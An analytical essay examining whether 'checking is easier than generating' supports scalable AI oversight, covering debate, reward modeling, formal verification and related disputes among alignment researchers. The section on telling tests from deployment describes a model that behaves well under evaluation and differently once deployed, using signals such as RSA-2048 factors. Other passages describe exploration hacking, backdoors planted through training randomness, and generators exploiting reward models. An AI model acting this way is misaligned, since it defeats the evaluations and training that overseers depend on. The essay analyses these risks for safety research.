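*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a human judge decides who wins. Part of its case is a theorem about a judge who works in polynomial time. Such a judge can settle questions in NP by reading one proof, and any question in PSPACE by listening to two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP and is probably much larger.

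Board games show why a debate helps. Suppose a game lasts 20 moves with ten options each, so there are 10^20 ways to play it. To find out whether the first player can force a win, a judge has two debaters play each other, follows that single game, and looks at the final position. If both debaters play perfectly, the first player wins exactly when a forced win exists.

The theorem assumes that debaters play perfectly, but training may not produce debaters that do. A debater who finds the right move 99% of the time gets through ten moves without a mistake only 90% of the time. A mistake matters only if the opponent can exploit it, so two equally fallible debaters may do better than this. Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy. In their experiment, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that had to name the digit. With six pixels, the classifier's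 accuracy was 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels and 59.4% when they were chosen at random. The debaters chose pixels by searching through possible debates, so the result does not show how well debaters would play after training.

People cannot judge every debate in a long training run, so "AI safety via debate" suggests training a model to predict their verdicts. Irving and colleagues reasoned that judging a debate is easier than debating, so this model can be less capable than the debaters and can learn from less data. The argument passes from a claim about how hard it is to judge a debate to a claim about how many examples are needed to learn to judge one. To justify that step, one would have to show that the learner chooses from fewer possible judges than possible debaters, or that training favours simple judges. As a safeguard, the researchers proposed comparing the model's verdicts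 with people's verdicts on the same debates. This would measure the model's average error, but debaters trained against the model would learn to produce the debates that it gets wrong.

### People as judges

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* mostly uses everyday examples to support the claim that work is easier to check than to do. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and managers can assess work in less time than it takes to do. Nobody has to train these judges, because they already know what to look for. If people also do the judging in Leike's plan, these examples are relevant evidence, and the claim that checking is easy to learn is unnecessary.

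Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Two committees that reviewed the same papers still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they would agree on 62.5% of decisions by chance. At 77% agreement, each would reject about 46% of the papers that the other accepted. The reviewers therefore agree much more often than chance would predict, but they could also agree on a wrong verdict.

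The 12 hours don't include the time the reviewers spent learning to review. Most of them produce similar papers themselves, which is partly how they learned to judge them. Peer review is therefore evidence that checking takes less time than producing for people who can do both, but it provides little evidence about which takes longer to learn.

Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising the dog in the encrypted file. When Leike gave such examples in a talk, an audience member replied that digital signatures are hard to produce without the secret key but easy for anyone to verify. Leike answered that the principle only has to hold for tasks of interest, and claimed that it holds for academic research, including alignment research. In the essay he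 adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, purely human research would have the same problem, because nobody who found a solution could convince anyone else.

That is a good reply to the view that people can't judge alignment research at all, but it is weaker when the research is designed to mislead them. Leike's example is a backdoor that a malicious AI system plants in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. He also suggests that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Other parts of alignment research are much easier to check than this, and the difference between the parts is a main theme of Joe Carlsmith's *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*.

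### Wentworth and Christiano on everyday cases

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that people conclude much more from P ≠ NP than it supports. The conjecture covers only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and Wentworth gives a counterexample from outside NP, where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts.

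The comparison in the halting example is uneven because the generator can pick any program, while the checker has to handle every program. For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can run the solver. That rule doesn't apply to the halting example, because the generator picks its own program rather than answering a question about a given one. The generator in an earlier section similarly picks its own number by adding one to the largest seen so far.

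Christiano replied that most people's intuition comes from experience rather than from P versus NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, catching a fraud often takes a small fraction of the effort of committing it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He also thought that borderline cases matter little when people delegate work. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one of 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller one, and if you cannot tell whether a program halts, you can send it back.

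Wentworth answered that reviewing looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He thought almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. He also expected asking for another attempt to fail against an adversary who looks for work that will pass the customer's checks and fool the customer. Christiano held that delegation only needs a meaningful chance of catching a problem. He added that AI assistants can search for flaws, and that people can confirm a flaw much more easily once someone has pointed it out.

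Christiano asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after an explanation. In the entries he had seen from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide faults in innocent-looking code, laypeople could easily recognise the faults once they were explained. Wentworth thought the lack of examples was weak evidence, because people would usually fail to notice such a vulnerability. Christiano replied that people can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or 100 hours to confirm, and that in software an actual attack settles whether a flaw is real.

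Christiano seems right that people can confirm most software flaws once they know where to look. Wentworth's worry still applies to the flaws that nobody reports. Suppose a program has ten flaws and an assistant finds each one independently with 95% probability. The programmer can confirm every report, but the assistant still has a 40% chance of missing at least one flaw.

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he guessed that Christiano considers checking easy in general, which would make delegation fundamentally viable. Christiano objected that his claim is comparative. A refrigerator may well have flaws its buyer never notices, but they count against his claim only if designing a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them.

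This dispute is almost entirely about how much time and skill a judge needs to assess a piece of work. Neither side's argument depends on how many examples it takes to train a judge. Even if Christiano is right on every point, a network trained to imitate human verdicts could need more data than a generator does, or could imitate the verdicts well on ordinary work but badly on deceptive work.

### Telling a test from deployment

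The same reasoning can favour an AI system over the people who oversee it. Evan Hubinger considers such a case in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, where a system tries to behave well in tests and differently once deployed. He argues that some properties of the world are easier to check than to produce, as with solutions to problems in NP. In his view, this "guarantees" that a sufficiently cautious system will be better at telling tests from deployment than any evaluator will be at fooling it.

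Christiano gives the example of a system that could behave well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The system can confirm the factors with one multiplication, but an evaluator who cannot factor the number cannot produce them to test how the system would then behave.

Such a system would never mistake a test for deployment as long as evaluators can't obtain the factors, but it might never recognise deployment either. Suppose evidence this strong appears in one of every 1,000 deployment conversations, and half of all conversations are tests. A system that assumes it is in a test whenever it lacks such evidence is right 50.05% of the time. Its method of recognising deployment is sound but far from complete, because it misses 999 of every 1,000 deployment conversations.

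To distinguish deployment from evaluation well, the system needs deployment to contain frequent signs that it can recognise and evaluators cannot fake. The definition of NP doesn't guarantee such signs, and many signs are as easy to produce as to recognise. Evaluators can also copy signs that they could not invent, for example by replaying recorded conversations with real users. Recordings go out of date, though, so the system could use current events to recognise a replay. Hubinger also already accepts that the system will miss many opportunities, since he requires it to be "quite conservative", and a system that plans one harmful act may need only one opportunity.

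The RSA test is a rule that someone can write down in advance. If the signs were subtler, such as the style of users' questions, the system would have to learn them, and it might have few examples that it knew came from deployment. The guarantee would then depend on a claim about learning, which Hubinger's comparison with NP does not support.

### Programs as judges

A program can replace the human judge without any learning. For instance, a computer can check mathematical proofs step by step if they are written in the language Lean. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents formal methods of this kind as a way to oversee AI systems. Its addendum discusses OpenAI's May 2026 report that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The addendum concludes that as such arguments become superhuman, "informal expert review will not scale by itself".

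For formal proofs, the complexity-theory claim is enough. People wrote the proof checker, it runs fast, and its verdict does not depend on the cleverness of the system that wrote the proof. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what everyone meant. *Asking the Right Question* leaves open whether AI systems could do this check, because knowing what people want may require being a person.

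*LLM verification* (2025) makes a similar distinction for software. Checking whether code passes a particular test takes little effort, while checking whether it fulfils its specification takes a lot. It suggests that a language model could check its own work by writing a Lean proof and validating it, writing tests and running them, or writing a checklist for an independent language model to go through. Ordinary programs can validate the proof and run the tests, although the tests may be poor. The checklist relies on a trained judge, so only the checklist needs evidence that a network can learn to check.

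In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. This "verifier's law" goes from easy checking to easy learning, but the learner is the generator. Wei counts a task as verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. A developer can then train the generator on a huge number of attempts.

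The law assumes that a checker already exists. Wei explains that people can make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. None of his five conditions covers how hard it is to learn a checker from examples. As evidence for the law, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks without an easy check tend not to become popular. AI's record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how it does on tasks that are hard to verify.

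A perfect checker also does not guarantee that training will succeed. Factoring RSA-2048 meets the first four of Wei's conditions, but a generator that never finds a factor receives no reward. Wei's last condition, that solutions can be ranked, addresses this problem. Hubinger describes a deliberate version of this failure, exploration hacking, in which a system avoids the actions that training would reward so that training cannot reinforce them.

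*The Verification Horizon* says the everyday intuition that checking is easier than producing is "being inverted" for coding agents, which can now easily produce complex candidate programs, while checking them reliably has become the harder part. Wei gives a similar example about diets. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this is good for people would take years.

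Both examples compare how hard it is to propose something with how hard it is to check it. P ≠ NP is compatible with both because it compares checking a solution with finding a correct one. If a coding agent produces ten plausible programs in a minute and one of them works, finding a correct program has not necessarily become easier than checking one. But an overseer receives proposals whether or not they are correct, and if they arrive faster than anyone can check them, it helps little that correct solutions are harder to find than to check.

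### When a trained model stands in for the judge

In their 2018 paper on reward modeling, Leike, Krueger and colleagues made two separate assumptions, that a system can learn users' intentions and that outcomes are often easier to evaluate than to produce. In their plan, recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help a user who can't judge a task alone. For example, if the user wants a fantasy novel, assistants might summarise the plot or check the grammar. Developers train each assistant with its own reward model. If evaluation is easier than production, each assistant has a simpler job than the main system. But at every level a reward model must also learn what the user wants, and the assumption that evaluation is easier doesn't imply that it can.

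The distinction is harder to see in the 2022 essay, where Leike writes that as long as evaluation is easier, developers can reach harder tasks by creating "evaluation (and thus training) signals". Evaluation signals do provide training signals if people score every attempt. Leike points out that training InstructGPT took only about 300,000 attempts, few enough for people to label each one by hand. At three minutes each, this would take 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of full-time work for one person. If each attempt were a research paper that took three hours to review, the scoring would take one person 450 years, so developers would want a reward model to do most of it.

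Leike offers evidence that reward models can learn, which is the best reply to the charge that he takes it for granted. Training from human preferences worked for Atari games, then for summarization, and then for InstructGPT. This evidence is separate from P ≠ NP and much more relevant to the reward model. But it comes from tasks that people can judge themselves, and Leike warns that the real problems have yet to appear because AI systems are not yet smarter than people.

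In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike extends the claim from people to machines more directly. He starts from the idea that evaluating AI systems should be easier than generating, so a human evaluator has an easier job, and then applies it to the AI assistant that helps with the evaluation. But developers have to train the assistant for this role, while a person brings years of learning to it. An assistant that knows the task well from pretraining may need little further training, but that depends on the model, not on how computationally difficult the task is.

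In *The no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis*, Carlsmith describes how AI help with checking could accumulate. Suppose people can get AI systems to perform a set of tasks S, even if the systems are misaligned. With these systems' help, people can check a larger set, S+, and then use systems that perform those tasks to check a still larger set, S++. A person remains the judge at each stage. The argument needs no reward model in principle, but the assistants' help must be good enough that people still judge each larger set correctly.

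A reward model that has learned to predict verdicts accurately may still be worse for training a generator than a less accurate one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two ways of training language models to act as judges. The first uses labelled examples to train a judge to give only a verdict, and the second uses reinforcement learning to train it to reason before giving one. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on ordinary tests, but generators trained with verdict-only judges usually gave better answers, as scored by a separate "gold" model, except among the smallest generators. In a further test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps produced a better generator than a later, more accurate version of the same judge.

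The gold model was a learned judge, so these scores may not match what people would prefer. In one setting, 94% of the best generator's answers began with the same line, so the gold model may have rewarded a template rather than good answers. Still, the experiment gives little reason to assume that accuracy on a fixed set of answers is enough to make a judge good for training.

### Judgement that the model already has

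In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared three abilities of language models: writing an answer (generation), predicting whether an answer has a flaw (discrimination), and describing the flaw in words (critique). A model that is better at discrimination than generation can recognise flaws that it doesn't avoid, and one that is better at discrimination than critique has information about flaws that it doesn't report.

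These comparisons use trained models, so they provide evidence about learning that P ≠ NP does not. Leike, who worked on the study, reports in the essay that the critiques helped people find 50% more flaws. The gap between discriminator and critic was surprisingly small, although it did not shrink in larger models. Leike took the small gap as a sign that models are fairly good at telling people what is wrong with their answers.

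A small gap can also mean that both abilities are poor. If a discriminator detects 60% of flaws and a critic describes 55%, the gap is only five percentage points, but the discriminator still misses 40% of the flaws. Leike replies that training can find any simple function of a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) that predicts the right verdict, so it would be very difficult for a model to hide what it knows from the discriminator. This is a plausible argument that checking can be easy to learn, but it requires correct labels and a model whose knowledge of the flaw is available in a simple form. If people don't notice a certain kind of flaw, they will label answers containing it as good, and the discriminator will learn to accept them.

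Beren Millidge's blog post *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) contains a similar idea, in a passage that people often quote on the forum LessWrong. Millidge writes that there are "general theoretical complexity priors to believe that judging is easier than generating". Millidge was responding to a conjecture, in a paper on training language models with human feedback, that reward models usually generalise better than generators. That conjecture is about learning, and Millidge gave the complexity argument as the third of five reasons to believe it.

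The complexity argument is that checking a proof takes much less time than finding one as proofs get longer, and that this "to some extent maps to" the difference between alignment and capabilities. Millidge concludes that an AI system's judgement of what people value will hold up in new situations better than its ability to get things done. A proof checker does not generalise from examples to new situations, so results about proofs do not support that conclusion without a further argument connecting the two.

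Millidge's first reason, that the reward model is often just a small network or even a single layer on top of the main model, is more relevant. If the main model represents an answer with 4,096 numbers, a single layer that accepts or rejects answers has 4,097 adjustable weights and a VC dimension of 4,097. If some setting of these weights gives a perfect checker, the number of examples needed for a 5% error is on the order of 4,097/0.05, or about 82,000. The bound on the number of examples is far higher if training can also adjust the main model's billions of weights.

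So a checker can be learned from few examples if one layer can produce the right judgement from what the model already learned in pretraining. This argument is close to Leike's argument about activations, and neither depends on P ≠ NP. The complete checker includes the main model, so it is not smaller than a generator built on the same model. It is unclear whether one layer is enough to judge work that goes beyond what people have written about.

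The second reason is that a reward model can treat anything uncertain as bad. That works only if the model can detect its own uncertainty, and a checker that rejects every doubtful answer may reject many good ones. Millidge also observes that young children know what they want long before they can bring it about. This is evidence about the order of learning, like the finding that language models recognise invented facts before they can recall them. But a reward model, unlike a child, has to learn what someone else wants.

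Millidge concedes that a generator trained directly against a reward model may find the reward model's weaknesses, especially if the generator is much more powerful. This partly conflicts with the first reason, because Millidge cites the small size of reward models as evidence that judging is easy, but a small reward model is also more likely to be exploited. Millidge's best reply is that language models learn about human values from a vast amount of ordinary text, so their judgement need not come only from the labels used to train the reward model. Developers can also limit how hard they optimise against the reward model.

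### The missing premises

P ≠ NP alone does not show that developers can train an overseer more cheaply than the system it oversees, and then use it to improve that system. An argument for that conclusion would also need these premises:

1. The task has a fast and reliable check, and the answers include whatever evidence the check needs. Formal proofs meet this condition, but nobody has shown that research plans do.
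2. The checker fits in a smaller network than the generator. Experiments on school arithmetic disagree about which of the two benefits more from size, and cryptography suggests that a tiny generator can defeat every checker of polynomial size.
3. The learner chooses from fewer checkers than generators, or training favours simple checkers. The theorem by Swamy and colleagues removes the advantage in data when the two classes are equivalent, and their experiments support a preference for simple checkers only indirectly.
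4. Training can find the checker in a reasonable time. It cannot do so for a checker with a hidden cryptographic key, although useful reward models show that it can get part of the way on many natural tasks.
5. The people or programs that label the training examples are right, including about flaws that someone has tried to hide. The disagreement between NeurIPS committees and Leike's example of a hidden backdoor both give reasons for doubt.
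6. The checker stays right on answers that a generator has learned to make it accept. Gao and colleagues measured how reward models fail this condition, and the guarantees of Balcan and colleagues can require far more examples than a low average error does.
7. The generator can find good answers with the checker's help. Irving and colleagues assumed this when they assumed perfect play, and exploration hacking is one way it could fail even with a perfect checker.
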